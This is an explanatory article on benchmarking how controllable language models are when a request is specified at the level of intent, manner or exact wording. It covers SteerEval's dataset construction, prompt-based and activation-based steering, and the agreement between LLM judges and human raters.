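# Measuring how well language models can be controlled, from general intent to exact wording

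## What does it mean to control a language model at different levels of specification?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Its users usually care about the manner of an answer as well as its content. For example, a company may want its support assistant to sound cheerful, and a teacher may want explanations that go over the main point twice. Steering means getting a model to behave in a requested way. Researchers measure how well steering works by using benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

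A specification level is how concrete a behavioural request is. For example, someone who wants more repetitive answers can ask a model to increase redundancy, to restate each point immediately in other words, or to include the characters "(i.e.,", which often open a restatement. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, use these requests to introduce SteerEval, a benchmark that covers one behavioural aim at three specification levels.

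At the intent level (L1), a request specifies what to express but not the manner or wording. At the manner level (L2), it also specifies how to express it, for example by a rhetorical strategy or a style. At the wording level (L3), it specifies a concrete feature of the text, such as a phrase, a symbol or a count. Suppose a model is asked when to water a cactus, and the L1 request is for redundancy. An answer that ends with a summary of itself would satisfy L1. "Water it when the soil is dry, that is, when it holds no moisture" would also satisfy L2, and putting the restatement in brackets after "i.e." would satisfy all three levels.

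A concept is the single behaviour that a test item targets, at any level of specification, and adherence is the degree to which a response does what the behavioural request asked. Controllability is broader than adherence, since it is how reliably someone can get a model's output to show a requested behaviour without spoiling the answer. Xu and colleagues accordingly look for output that expresses the concept better than before and still follows the user's instruction in fluent language. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts attempts into three outcomes, and illustrates them with the question "What is machine learning?" and a request for emojis. A definition with no emojis is under-steered, a coherent definition with emojis is a success, and a definition that turns into a long run of emojis is over-steered.

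Damage to the answer is one example of a side effect, a change that nobody asked for. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes side effects from miscalibration, which is an error in the requested change itself. If a request for easier reading also makes a text less formal, the loss of formality is a side effect, even if the reading difficulty is exactly as requested. Miscalibration improved somewhat within model families, but side effects were severe in every model tested.

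Control also implies that the request made a difference, so the comparison starts from an unsteered baseline, in which the same model answers the same questions with no behavioural request or intervention. Fan and colleagues drop every pairing of question and concept in which the baseline already shows the behaviour. They give the example of a formal, academic tone, which a model is likely to use anyway when it summarises an academic paper.

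Specification level is independent of subject area. Xu and colleagues group their concepts into three domains (language features, sentiment and personality) and specify each one at all three levels.

| Domain | Intent (L1) | Manner (L2) | Wording (L3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language features | Increase redundancy | Paraphrase each point immediately | Include "(i.e.," |
| Sentiment | Show high enthusiasm | Use celebratory emphasis | Include "hooray" |
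| Personality | Show autonomy | Present choices as self-directed | Include "self-authored" |

Along a row, the aim stays the same while the request becomes more specific, which is harder to arrange than it looks. Fan and colleagues also divide their 150 concepts by abstraction, into 50 low, 50 middle and 50 high, but the aims differ between groups. The low group includes emojis and capital letters, the middle group includes asking a clarifying question, and the high group includes speaking as a caring peer. If a method does worse on emojis than on the caring peer, the cause could be the concreteness of the request or its subject. Abstraction in their sense is also not quite the same as specification level, since their high group includes "response mentions machine learning", which a word search would nearly settle.

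### Where the three levels come from

Xu and colleagues borrowed their levels from the vision scientist David Marr, who argued that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three kinds of explanation. The computational level covers what the system does and why. The algorithmic level covers the representation it uses and the procedure it follows. The implementational level covers the physical device. Marr used the example of a supermarket cash register, which performs addition. Addition is the right operation partly because the order in which goods reach the till should not change the bill. The register might represent numbers as Arabic numerals and add them by carrying digits, and it runs on wires and transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure on different hardware. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio,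 1976) gave an earlier version with four levels, including a separate one for implementing an algorithm in particular mechanisms.

In SteerEval, intent corresponds to Marr's computational level, manner to the algorithmic and wording to the implementational. Marr's levels constrain each other only loosely, because several algorithms can carry out one computation and several devices can run one algorithm. Similarly, a writer can be redundant in many manners, and can word one of them, immediate paraphrase, in many ways.

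The analogy is loose in a more important respect. Marr gave three accounts of the same cash register, all true at once, whereas SteerEval has three different requests, and a model can satisfy one and fail another. L3 is also not "implementational" in Marr's sense, because a language model's hardware is the chips it runs on, while "(i.e.," is part of the output, like the paraphrase that follows it. Xu and colleagues also suppose that behaviours sit at different depths within a model, with personality as a lasting disposition at the top, sentiment in the middle and language features near the surface. This hypothesis about the model's internals needs separate evidence, because a sensible way of sorting requests does not support it.

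A closer ancestor is natural language generation, the field that built programs to turn data into text long before large language models existed. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) distinguishes strategic generation, which is deciding what to say, from tactical generation, which is planning and producing the sentences. Willem Levelt's influential model of human speech production makes a similar division. Reiter's *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* (1994) surveyed five systems built with applications in mind. Their designers held quite different linguistic theories, but all five systems used much the same one-way sequence of stages: content determination, sentence planning and surface generation. Reiter and Dale's *Building applied natural language generation systems* later divided the process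 more finely into six tasks, from content determination through word choice to linguistic realisation.

Reiter, in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, illustrates each stage with small examples. A program might first decide to report that Sam has high blood pressure and that Sam has low blood sugar. Sentence planning merges the two statements into one sentence and replaces repeated names with pronouns, without changing the information. Realisation then handles grammar and punctuation, including details such as writing "boxes" instead of "boxs". These stages do not correspond exactly to SteerEval's levels, because Reiter places the rhetorical organisation of a text in the first stage, with the choice of content, while Xu and colleagues treat a rhetorical strategy as a matter of manner.

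Researchers in that field also disputed whether the stages separate cleanly, and one objection applies to requests for exact wording. In French, the pronouns *le* and *la* both shorten to *l'* before a vowel, so a program cannot tell whether a pronoun will be ambiguous until it knows the next word. The earlier decision about whether to use a pronoun therefore depends on later wording. Reiter still thought the one-way sequence worth keeping, because programs built that way are far easier to debug. The L3 request for "(i.e.," similarly affects content, because the writer has to find something in the answer that can be restated. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that constraints at this level may interfere with following the user's instruction.

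### Why each level needs its own test

An enthusiastic response need not contain "hooray", and a report that the crowd had stopped shouting hooray by noon contains the word but expresses no enthusiasm. In the redundancy example, "Water it when the soil is dry (i.e., about every three weeks)" also has the required characters, but the bracket adds a new fact instead of repeating one. The L3 concepts in SteerEval do mention their purpose ("Use hooray to express enthusiasm"), but the change Xu and colleagues describe is from a text without the word to a text with it.

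The manner level (L2) is tied more closely to intent (L1), since an L2 request keeps the L1 aim and adds a way of pursuing it. An answer that meets the L2 request should therefore meet the L1 request too. But an answer can meet only the L1 request. For example, if L1 asks for redundancy and L2 asks for it through paraphrasing whole points, a model can be redundant by padding every sentence with synonyms and never paraphrase a whole point.

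The levels also differ in base rate, which is how often a behaviour appears without steering. Xu and colleagues describe L1 behaviours as common in ordinary text and L3 features as rare. An unsteered model may well sound enthusiastic about a birthday party, but it will hardly ever produce "self-authored".

A single average over a mixed list of concepts hides differences in control between levels of specification. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counts both "terms related to apple trees" and "include a telephone number in your response" as steering concepts. A method could do well on such a list because it handles themes, yet fail nearly every demand for an exact feature. This is plausible because Xu and colleagues found that control often weakens as the specification becomes more concrete.

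### Two ways of exerting control

Prompt-based steering controls a model's output by adding instructions or examples to the input, without changing the model itself. SteerEval places a prompt about the concept before the user's question, either alone or with three example pairs. In each pair, one answer shows the concept and the other does the opposite.

Activation-based steering changes the model's internal activations while it generates text. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it represents the token as a long list of numbers, the vector h. The intervention replaces h at a chosen layer with

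h + αv

where v is a steering vector, a direction associated with the concept, and α is the steering strength, the factor that multiplies v before the addition. Xu and colleagues intervene at a single layer in the middle or later part of the model, for example the 20th in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

The strength α has to be chosen carefully, because a small value may change nothing and a large one produces the run of emojis described above. It also has no natural unit. On two of the three models that Fan and colleagues tested, vectors from a trained linear classifier needed strengths roughly 20 times larger than vectors from simple averaging to have a comparable effect. Xu and colleagues therefore search for a suitable α separately for each concept, using questions set aside for the purpose.

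SteerEval includes three ways of obtaining v. The simplest is DiffMean, short for difference in means. As Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, define it, one averages the activations from texts that show the concept, averages those from texts that do not, and subtracts:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average activation is (5, 1) for the positive texts and (2, 1) for the negative texts. The difference is (3, 0). Scaling it to length one, as Wu and colleagues do, gives (1, 0). Steering with α = 4 then adds (4, 0), which moves an activation of (0.5, 2) to (4.5, 2). The second number doesn't change because its average is the same for both sets of texts.

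The *AxBench* version of principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the positive texts. It subtracts the mean of their activations and takes as v the direction along which the results vary most. This direction may have little to do with the concept, since texts that all sound enthusiastic may differ mainly in topic or length.

Neither of these involves any training of the vector; *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls DiffMean "optimization-free". RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering), which Wu and colleagues introduced in their paper on representation steering, learns v from preference pairs. Each pair consists of an ordinary answer y and an answer yᶜ to the same question that incorporates the concept. Training adjusts v so that the model favours yᶜ when αv is added, and favours y when the procedure removes the component of the activations that points along v. For the first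 of these aims, the quantity to be made large is

Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / |yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ) − (1 / |y|) log p(y)

Both probabilities come from the steered model, and dividing by the lengths |yᶜ| and |y| keeps long answers from being penalized for their length. The weight β⁺ is at least 1 and grows as the steered answer becomes less probable under the unsteered model, relative to the ordinary answer.

"Reference-free" means the objective does not keep the steered model close to the unsteered one, unlike the objective of an earlier preference method. Wu and colleagues removed this constraint because steering often aims at text that the model would otherwise almost never produce, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

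When a request is as concrete as L3, a prompt can include the exact characters "(i.e.,", while a steering vector is only a direction derived from examples. Steering also adds the same αv to the activations at every step of generation, although the characters belong in one or two places in the answer.

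## How is a test built that makes the same request at three levels?

To compare control across specification levels, researchers need test items that share an aim and differ only in how concretely they specify it. Xu and colleagues had a language model write such items for SteerEval and then had people check them. Following five sets of instructions in turn, the model described a domain, listed concepts at three levels, wrote questions for each concept, rewrote the questions, and wrote two contrasting answers to each.

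### From a domain to a chain of concepts

The process starts with a keyword that names a domain, such as "sentiment". The model expands it into a paragraph of roughly 80 to 120 words on what the domain includes and excludes. The paragraph for reasoning patterns, for example, includes the choice of premises and the handling of uncertainty, but excludes rhetorical style and factual knowledge. The model receives this paragraph again when it invents concepts, to keep a list of sentiments from including personality traits. Such overlap would make a difference in scores between the two domains hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues also forbid examples in the paragraph, since an example could determine the concepts in advance.

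The model then builds a tree with L1 concepts at the top, L2 concepts under each L1 concept, and L3 concepts under each L2 concept. An L1 concept has to name a broad orientation within the domain without mentioning any method. "Express positive sentiment throughout all responses" is acceptable, but "Use seasonal imagery to convey optimism" is not, because imagery is a method. An L2 concept adds a recognisable strategy, and an L3 concept adds a single feature that a program could find. One sample chain in the instructions goes from positive sentiment to images of natural growth to the word "vernalization", a botanical term for how cold makes some plants flower.

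The tree avoids the weakness of Fan and colleagues' concept groups, whose low, middle and high concepts have different aims. The levels also have to be strictly separate, because if an L1 request already included a strategy, the L1 and L2 scores would measure nearly the same thing.

Xu and colleagues' instructions require each L3 feature to prove that the response used the L2 strategy, but some of the published examples don't meet this requirement. The "(i.e.," request does, because its stated purpose is immediate paraphrase, which is the L2 strategy. But the stated purpose of "hooray" is to express enthusiasm, which is the L1 aim, and "self-authored" likewise refers to the L1 aim of autonomy. A response could meet either of these L3 requests without using the L2 strategy.

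### Questions that do not invite the behaviour

For each concept, the model writes 80 training questions and 40 test questions, more than the benchmark finally uses. The steering vectors and the examples in prompts come from the training questions, and the test questions measure the outcome. The two sets must not overlap, or a method could do well by repeating answers it was trained on.

Each question has to concern a situation in which the concept could affect the answer, so "What is 2+2?" would be a poor test of gratitude. Xu and colleagues also want ordinary situations, such as a colleague staying late to help with a deadline, and exclude far-fetched ones, such as a billionaire funding one's dreams. They spread the questions over seven formats, including advice, explanations and short pieces of writing. At most 20% of the questions can describe an event and ask for a reply. Without this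 variety, a method for expressing gratitude might seem to work generally when it works only in replies to favours.

When a question suits a concept well, a model tends to express that concept even without steering, as with pride in response to "How did you achieve such great success?" Xu and colleagues call this problem concept leakage. To avoid it, they have the model rewrite every question so that a typical assistant would express a related but different concept. In their example, the question about success becomes "Who were the mentors or teammates that supported you during this project?" A typical answer to this expresses gratitude, so if a steered model takes the credit instead, the steering is the likely reason.

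Fan and colleagues discard pairings that show the concept without steering, so their method relies on how the tested model actually behaves. Rewriting depends on a guess about what a typical assistant would say, and that guess is often wrong, or at least incomplete. On SteerEval's L1 concepts, unsteered models still averaged between 0.38 and 1.40 on a 0-to-4 scale for showing the concept, depending on the model and domain.

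Rewriting also has a drawback, because the new question conflicts with the request. Another example in the instructions turns "I'm so sad my dog died" into a question about survival rates for the breed. The matching answer gives an average lifespan and then offers sympathy for the loss of a pet. But the rewritten question doesn't mention a loss, so the answer includes condolences for a death that may never have happened. In the example for creativity, the question is about safety protocols for astronauts. The matching answer notes that standard protocols exist and then describes imaginary AI companions that predict danger by analysing dreams, which is creative but barely answers the question.

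A method can therefore lose marks for relevance because it successfully expressed the concept. This makes SteerEval a reasonable test of whether a method can override a model's usual behaviour, but a less reliable guide to everyday control. Someone who wants an enthusiastic assistant mostly wants enthusiasm where it fits, which may be easier for a model than its SteerEval scores suggest.

### Answers that differ in few words

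In the last step, the model writes two answers to each rewritten question, each under 100 tokens. The matching answer shows the concept, the non-matching answer shows its opposite, and the two should share as many words as possible. Shared wording matters most clearly for DiffMean, because any consistent difference between the two sets of answers ends up in the steering vector. If the enthusiastic answers were also longer, for example, the vector would partly represent length.

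The dataset catalogue *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* describes a minimal pair as two answers to one prompt that differ along a single behavioural axis while the meaning stays fixed. The sample pair for pride in SteerEval's instructions changes the meaning. The matching answer includes "I drove the vision and execution", and the non-matching answer has "they" in place of "I". Only a few words differ, but they change who did the work. A vector built from such pairs might make a model claim credit without making it sound proud of shared work.

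The non-matching answer in this pair also expresses gratitude, which the rewritten question invites. A vector derived from the difference between the answers therefore points from gratitude to pride, and may be less effective on questions that invite neither. For some other concepts, the two answers cannot differ by only a small edit. A redundant answer usually has more words than a concise one, so the two can hardly be the same length.

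Suppose the model is working on high enthusiasm. It might first write the question "I've just passed my driving test. How would you reply?" Almost any assistant would respond with congratulations, so the rewriting step could turn the question towards caution: "I've just passed my driving test. What should I check before my first motorway trip?" A typical answer would list the tyres, the fuel and the route. The pairs of answers might then look like this:

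| Concept | Matching answer | Non-matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| L1: show high enthusiasm | Check the tyres, fuel and route. I'm so excited about your trip. | Check the tyres, fuel and route. I'm indifferent about your trip. |
| L2: use celebratory emphasis | You passed, what a triumph! Now check the tyres, fuel and route. | You passed, which is good. Now check the tyres, fuel and route. |
| L3: include "hooray" | You passed, hooray! Now check the tyres, fuel and route. | You passed! Now check the tyres, fuel and route. |

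The L1 answer is enthusiastic without celebrating anything. At L2, both answers praise the driver, because Xu and colleagues specify a contrast between energetic and neutral praise. At L3, both answers include the exclamation mark, since a steering vector might otherwise capture the punctuation along with the word.

This example uses the same question at all three levels, but SteerEval's questions differ because the model writes and rewrites a separate set for each concept. The questions for "hooray" might be about birthday parties, while those for enthusiasm are about office emails. If a method does worse on "hooray", the cause could be the more concrete request or the different questions.

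### Size and quality control

SteerEval has three domains, three levels in each domain and eight concepts at each level, which makes 72 concepts. Each concept has 105 samples: 70 for training, 30 for testing and 5 for validation, which in this case means choosing the steering strength. A sample is one question with its two answers. The total is

3 × 3 × 8 × 105 = 7,560 samples,

of which 2,160 are for testing.

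Xu and colleagues separately built a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, which also has eight concepts at each level. One of its L1 concepts is to apply deductive reasoning, and a sample question is how to decide whether a board game move is legal when the rules are ambiguous. The speaker in the matching answer says they rely strictly on the stated rules, while the speaker in the non-matching answer says they rely on intuition. Neither answer works through an actual move, so the pair contrasts two descriptions of reasoning, and a model could learn to talk about deductive reasoning without using it.

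For quality control, a program first discarded malformed output. Several annotators then reviewed 20 candidate concepts for each domain and level, checking plausibility, clarity and fit with what users might want, and kept a concept only if they all agreed. Finally, annotators checked a random 20% of the samples and judged 94.1% of those valid.

To measure how consistently the annotators judged, Xu and colleagues report a Cohen's κ (kappa) of 0.82. This statistic corrects the agreement between two annotators for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

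κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each passed the same proportion of items but chose them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction is important when nearly everything passes. If both annotators pass 94.1% of samples, they would agree on about 89% by chance (pₑ = 0.941² + 0.059² ≈ 0.889), and a κ of 0.82 would correspond to agreement on about 98%.

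These are good figures for a dataset that a model wrote. If the checked samples are typical, about 450 of the 7,560 samples have some fault, which is tolerable when the methods being compared differ widely. However, an overall pass rate does not show whether the faults are concentrated at one level. Checking samples one at a time is also unlikely to reveal a bias shared by the whole set, such as questions that all steer the model away from the requested behaviour.

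### Other meanings of "level"

Other benchmarks define "level" differently, so their results are not directly comparable with SteerEval's. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds one constraint at each level, up to five at level 5. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films at level 1 and for five Chinese films released before 1990 at level 2. The 820 instructions include constraints on content, situation, style and format, and mixtures of these. Two annotators checked whether each added constraint was valid, and a third stepped in when they disagreed.

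This design can show how many demands a model can meet at once, but it does not isolate concreteness. One level 1 instruction already requires a table with columns headed "Reason" and "Explanation", a demand that would belong at L3 in SteerEval. A level 2 instruction asks for an answer in the style of Shakespeare with a touch of humour, both of which concern manner. In one category, the level depends on the number of misleading examples in the prompt, from none at level 1 to four at level 5, rather than on the number of demands on the answer.

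Each FollowBench instruction keeps the earlier constraints, but a model that fails at one level does not always fail at higher levels. Jiang and colleagues found that when GPT-4 (in its November 2023 version) failed at one level, it also failed at higher levels 42.2% of the time. For ChatGLM3-6B, a much smaller model, the figure was 64.0%. The model writes a new answer at each level, so an early failure may be an accident that it does not repeat. Similarly, when a model answers SteerEval's requests separately, success on a more specific request does not guarantee success on the general one.

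Adding requirements is still a common way to define levels. *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models* (2026) uses this method for generated motion instead of text.

ASTEER, the dataset Fan and colleagues built on their 150 concepts, instead pairs every concept with the same 50 general prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They ran three models with two steering methods and many steering strengths, which produced about 1.4 million responses. Because the prompts are the same for every concept, a difference between two concepts cannot come from one having easier questions. ASTEER is therefore better suited than SteerEval to comparing individual concepts. However, it cannot show what happens to one aim as the request becomes more concrete, because the aims differ between groups. General prompts also suit some concepts better than others. For example,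 a warning fits more naturally into advice about ladders than into a list of synonyms.

AxBench has no levels. Wu and colleagues wanted to compare many methods on a large and varied set of concepts, because earlier tests had covered only a few methods on a small scale. They took 500 concepts from descriptions of features in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a language model's activations from a large stock of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature's description briefly summarizes the text that seems to activate it. The test instructions come from Alpaca-Eval, a general set of user requests, so they have no particular connection with the concepts.

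A list like this can show which methods do best on average over many narrow topics. It is less useful for studying specification because nobody chose the concepts to represent different levels. Xu and colleagues also point out that concepts from this source are often fine-grained. Fan and colleagues decided against using it for ASTEER because many entries are too narrow to suit a wide range of prompts. One of their examples is "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", which would be hard to work naturally into a recipe.

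Feature descriptions can also be a poor guide to what the features do. On AxBench, sparse autoencoders steered worse than much simpler methods. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, and the autoencoders then scored close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. The earlier low scores were therefore partly due to the choice of features and labels, not just to the limits of the method.

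"Level" can also mean how strongly a model should follow a single instruction. *DIAL* (2026) presents a method that uses a number to set the strength of a persona. Across the models tested, raising that number from 0.5 to 2 changed the average persona score by 34 to 66 points out of 100. Writing the desired strength into the prompt changed the score by at most 6.6 points between the lowest and highest settings. Strength is separate from specification, so "be slightly enthusiastic" and "be wildly enthusiastic" are both L1 requests, since neither fixes the manner or the wording.

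### What else changes with the level

SteerEval comes closest of these benchmarks to varying concreteness alone, but its levels also differ in other respects, most importantly rarity. Xu and colleagues instructed the model to choose L3 features that seldom appear unless someone asks for them, which makes it easier to tell whether steering worked. If "hooray" appears in an answer about tyre pressure, the steering almost certainly caused it, whereas "the" would appear anyway.

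But a concrete request can be for something common. "Include the word because" is as exact as "include the word hooray", and many explanations would satisfy the first by accident. In SteerEval, the requested behaviour becomes both more concrete and less common from L1 to L3, so a method that fails at L3 may be bad at exact wording or at producing unusual text of any kind. To separate these explanations, a benchmark would need common and rare targets at every level. Rhymed couplets, for example, would be a rare L2 target that doesn't require any particular word.

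L3 also mixes several kinds of demand. The instructions set approximate shares for the L3 concepts: 25% rare vocabulary, 20% structure or formatting, 15% punctuation, and 10% each for mixed languages or code, numbers or dates, length, and named people, places or ideas. These are very different tasks for a steering vector, which might well make one word more likely but has no obvious way to stop a model after exactly four sentences. The three main domains have 24 L3 concepts, so a 10% share is only two or three concepts, too few for a reliable result on length or dates alone.

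Some of the sample L3 features cannot be fully checked by a text search. One request requires "vernalization" as a metaphor, and a search can find the word but cannot establish that it is used metaphorically. Another calls for a food-related metaphor or analogy, which no simple search would identify. These requests have a concrete part and a part that needs judgment, so they fall somewhere between L2 and L3.

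The concepts also may not represent what people want from a model. The model that wrote them was given sample trees for sentiment, personality and reasoning style, which closely resemble SteerEval's own domains. Its concepts may stay close to those samples, or to the kinds of behaviour a language model readily generates. Human review can remove bad concepts, but it does not reveal which useful ones are missing. Comparing the concepts with requests from real conversations would help, particularly at L3, where users probably care about word limits and required phrases more often than about botanical metaphors.

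The mismatch between questions would be easier to fix. The three concepts in a chain could share one set of questions, as all the concepts in ASTEER share the same 50 prompts. A model would then answer the question about the motorway trip once for each level, so a difference between the answers could no longer come from the question.

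## How can adherence to an intent or a manner be scored?

A text can be enthusiastic without using any particular word, so a program can't detect enthusiasm by matching words. Scores at the intent level (L1) and the manner level (L2) therefore depend on judgement. People could judge the responses, but testing three models under six conditions on SteerEval's 2,160 questions produces nearly 39,000 of them. Most benchmarks of this kind instead use an LLM judge, a language model that scores responses against a written rubric.

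### SteerEval's concept rubric

The judge in SteerEval is gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. It receives the concept and the response, writes a short explanation, and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 4, called the concept score. Xu and colleagues instruct it to consider only whether the concept is present and accurately expressed. It has to ignore grammar and coherence, since relevance and fluency get ratings of their own. The rubric includes worked examples for the concept "expressing joy and happiness":

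| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The concept is absent | A forecast of rain |
| 1 | The words appear with the wrong meaning, or the response just copies the phrase | The same forecast with "Expressing joy and happiness" added at the end |
| 2 | The concept gets a passing mention | A woman smiles at happy childhood memories |
| 3 | The concept is clear but not the main focus | The writer is thrilled about a promotion |
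| 4 | The concept is the dominant theme | People laugh, cheer and hug in the happiest moment of their lives |

The score of 1 closes an obvious loophole, because a model could otherwise earn marks by repeating its instructions.

Take the driver who has just passed a test and asks what to check before a first motorway trip. The L1 concept is high enthusiasm, and two models respond:

- Response A: "Check the tyres, the fuel and the route, and leave plenty of space in heavy traffic. Have a great trip!"
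- Response B: "How exciting, your first motorway trip! Check the tyres, the fuel and the route tonight so nothing holds you up. You're going to love it!"

Response A would probably get a 2, because only the closing wish has any warmth. Response B deserves at least a 3. Whether it deserves a 4 depends on what "main focus" means, because its subject is preparing a car but its tone is enthusiastic almost throughout. If "dominant theme" refers to the subject, a useful answer about tyres would rarely get a 4.

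In practice, gpt-4.1-mini does not seem to apply the rubric that strictly. When Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B three example pairs for each L2 concept in language features, its responses averaged 3.41 for the concept and 3.93 for relevance, so at least a third of them must have scored 4 on both.

The rubric is harder to apply at L2. If the concept is celebratory emphasis, which calls for energetic praise, Response A should get a 0. Response B is excited about the trip but doesn't praise the driver or mention the test. A strict judge would give it a 0 too, while a lenient one might count the excitement as celebration and give it a 2 or 3. The word "theme" is a poor fit for a manner of writing. For example, a writer applies immediate paraphrase to each point, and the rubric doesn't define how many points need paraphrasing for a score of 3 or 4.

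The judge scores the concept without access to the user's question, so the score cannot reflect whether the behaviour suits the situation. A cheerful reply to news of a bereavement could get a 4 for enthusiasm.

### One rating or several yes/no questions

A checklist replaces the single rating with several yes/no questions. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for instruction following, splits each instruction into simple requirements. A judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the score is the share of requirements met.

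For celebratory emphasis, the checklist might have three questions:

1. Does the answer express enthusiasm?
2. Does it praise or celebrate something the user did?
3. Is the praise energetic?

Response B gets one yes out of three. If it opened with "You passed, what a triumph!", it would get all three. The separate answers show that the original response had the right aim but lacked the requested manner. A graded score of 1 or 2 would leave the reason unclear.

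Checklists suit L2 better than L1, because an L2 request already has two parts, an aim and a way of pursuing it. An L1 request, such as one for enthusiasm, has little to split. A checklist of exclamation marks, strong adjectives and compliments would impose a manner that the request deliberately leaves open, and would wrongly fail a quietly eager answer.

Checklists have other weaknesses. Each question normally counts equally, even if one is much more important. The questions can also overlap, so an answer can lose two marks for one fault. For example, an answer with no praise fails both the second and third questions above. And yes/no questions cannot distinguish faint from intense enthusiasm unless some of them ask about degree.

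Graded rubrics are still common in 2026, though some combine more criteria into one score than others. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) uses a rubric covering correctness, instruction following, relevance, clarity and writing constraints, but the judge returns a single score from 0 to 100. A 60 could mean a correct answer that ignored the instructions or one that followed them but contained a factual error. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) instead collects separate scores from 0 to 2 for the concept, instruction following and fluency. Like SteerEval's three ratings, these distinguish a failure to show the behaviour from damage to the answer.

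### How far judges agree with people

Xu and colleagues checked gpt-4.1-mini as a judge by comparing its concept scores with human scores for 432 responses, and they report three statistics. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two rankings of the responses match. The Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the two sets of scores is to a straight line. Weighted kappa extends the κ used to check the dataset to ordered scores, by counting large disagreements more than small ones.

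| Statistic | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

These are good results for L1 and L2, but the small difference between them means little. The total of 432 equals one response for each of the 72 concepts under each of the six conditions, which would be 144 responses per level. With samples that small, chance could easily produce the gap between 0.81 and 0.83.

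Agreement is higher at L3 by too much to be chance. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the concepts being better defined. That is plausible, since people and a judge can easily agree on whether "hooray" is there, even if a rubric about themes may be an odd fit for exact wording. Another likely cause is the number of responses that scored 0. At L3, the unsteered models and the two simplest kinds of steering vector (PCA and DiffMean) averaged between 0 and 0.41 in the three main domains. These conditions probably supplied about half of the L3 sample, and nearly all of their responses would have scored 0.

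Including responses that clearly lack a behaviour can greatly raise the correlation between a judge's scores and people's. Suppose people give four responses scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge gives the same responses 3, 2, 4 and 3. The judge is wrong by one point every time, and the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 0. If we add four responses that lack the behaviour completely, and people and the judge score them all 0, the Pearson correlation rises to 0.90 and the Spearman correlation to 0.88. Weighted kappa, in the version that Xu and colleagues use, also rises from 0 to 0.90. But the judge is no better at telling a partial success from a full one.

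This also affects L1 and L2, but less strongly, because unsteered models show those behaviours more often. Even so, part of the 0.81 at L1 must come from the easy task of telling responses with no enthusiasm from responses with plenty.

### Consistency, correlation and exact agreement

A judge is consistent if it gives the same response the same score each time. Its scores correlate with people's if the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and agree exactly if they are identical. If a judge always scores one point higher than people, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs but never agree exactly, and it would make every method look one point better than it is.

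Tiwari tested consistency directly. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times, and nine people scored the same answers.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Pearson correlation with people | Average excess over people's scores (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 |

The more consistent judge gave higher scores, and its scores agreed less with people's. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with people. Judges can therefore agree because they make the same mistake, so adding a second judge doesn't replace human ratings.

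Tiwari's results are probably worse than those SteerEval's judge would produce, because the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the judges rated overall quality instead of adherence to a concept. But the results still show how much a judge's reliability can depend on the task. On instruction following, LLaMA-3-8B's ratings correlated with people's at 0.46 and Qwen2.5-7B's at 0.15. On mathematics the order reversed, with 0.03 for LLaMA and 0.51 for Qwen. A judge that scores adherence to an intent reliably may likewise be unreliable for a manner.

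Macocco and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation-based steering, with the open model OLMo2-32B as the judge. To validate it, they scored 1,200 responses themselves without knowing which model or method had produced them. Their published comparison covers 1,188 of these:

| Rating | Identical scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 0.620 |
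| Instruction following | 817 | 0.456 |

Fluency has more identical scores than the concept rating but a lower kappa. The reason is that kappa corrects for chance. In the version used here,

κ = 1 − (average difference between the two scores) / (average difference expected by chance).

Concept ratings differed by 0.21 points on average, compared with the 0.96 points that the reported kappa implies would occur by chance. Fluency ratings differed by 0.17 points, compared with 0.44 by chance. The fluency scores varied less, so two raters would often have matched even if they had ignored the text.

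The weak result for instruction following came from 176 cases in which the judge gave a 2 and the person gave a 1. For example, the prompt "Explain a belief" produced a definition of the word "belief". The judge rated this as closely related to the instruction, while people rated it as faulty, presumably because it did not explain any particular belief. When Macocco and colleagues accounted for this mismatch, agreement was close to that for the other ratings. The judge applied the criterion differently from people, so scoring the same responses again would not have revealed the problem, but a clearer rubric might well have prevented it.

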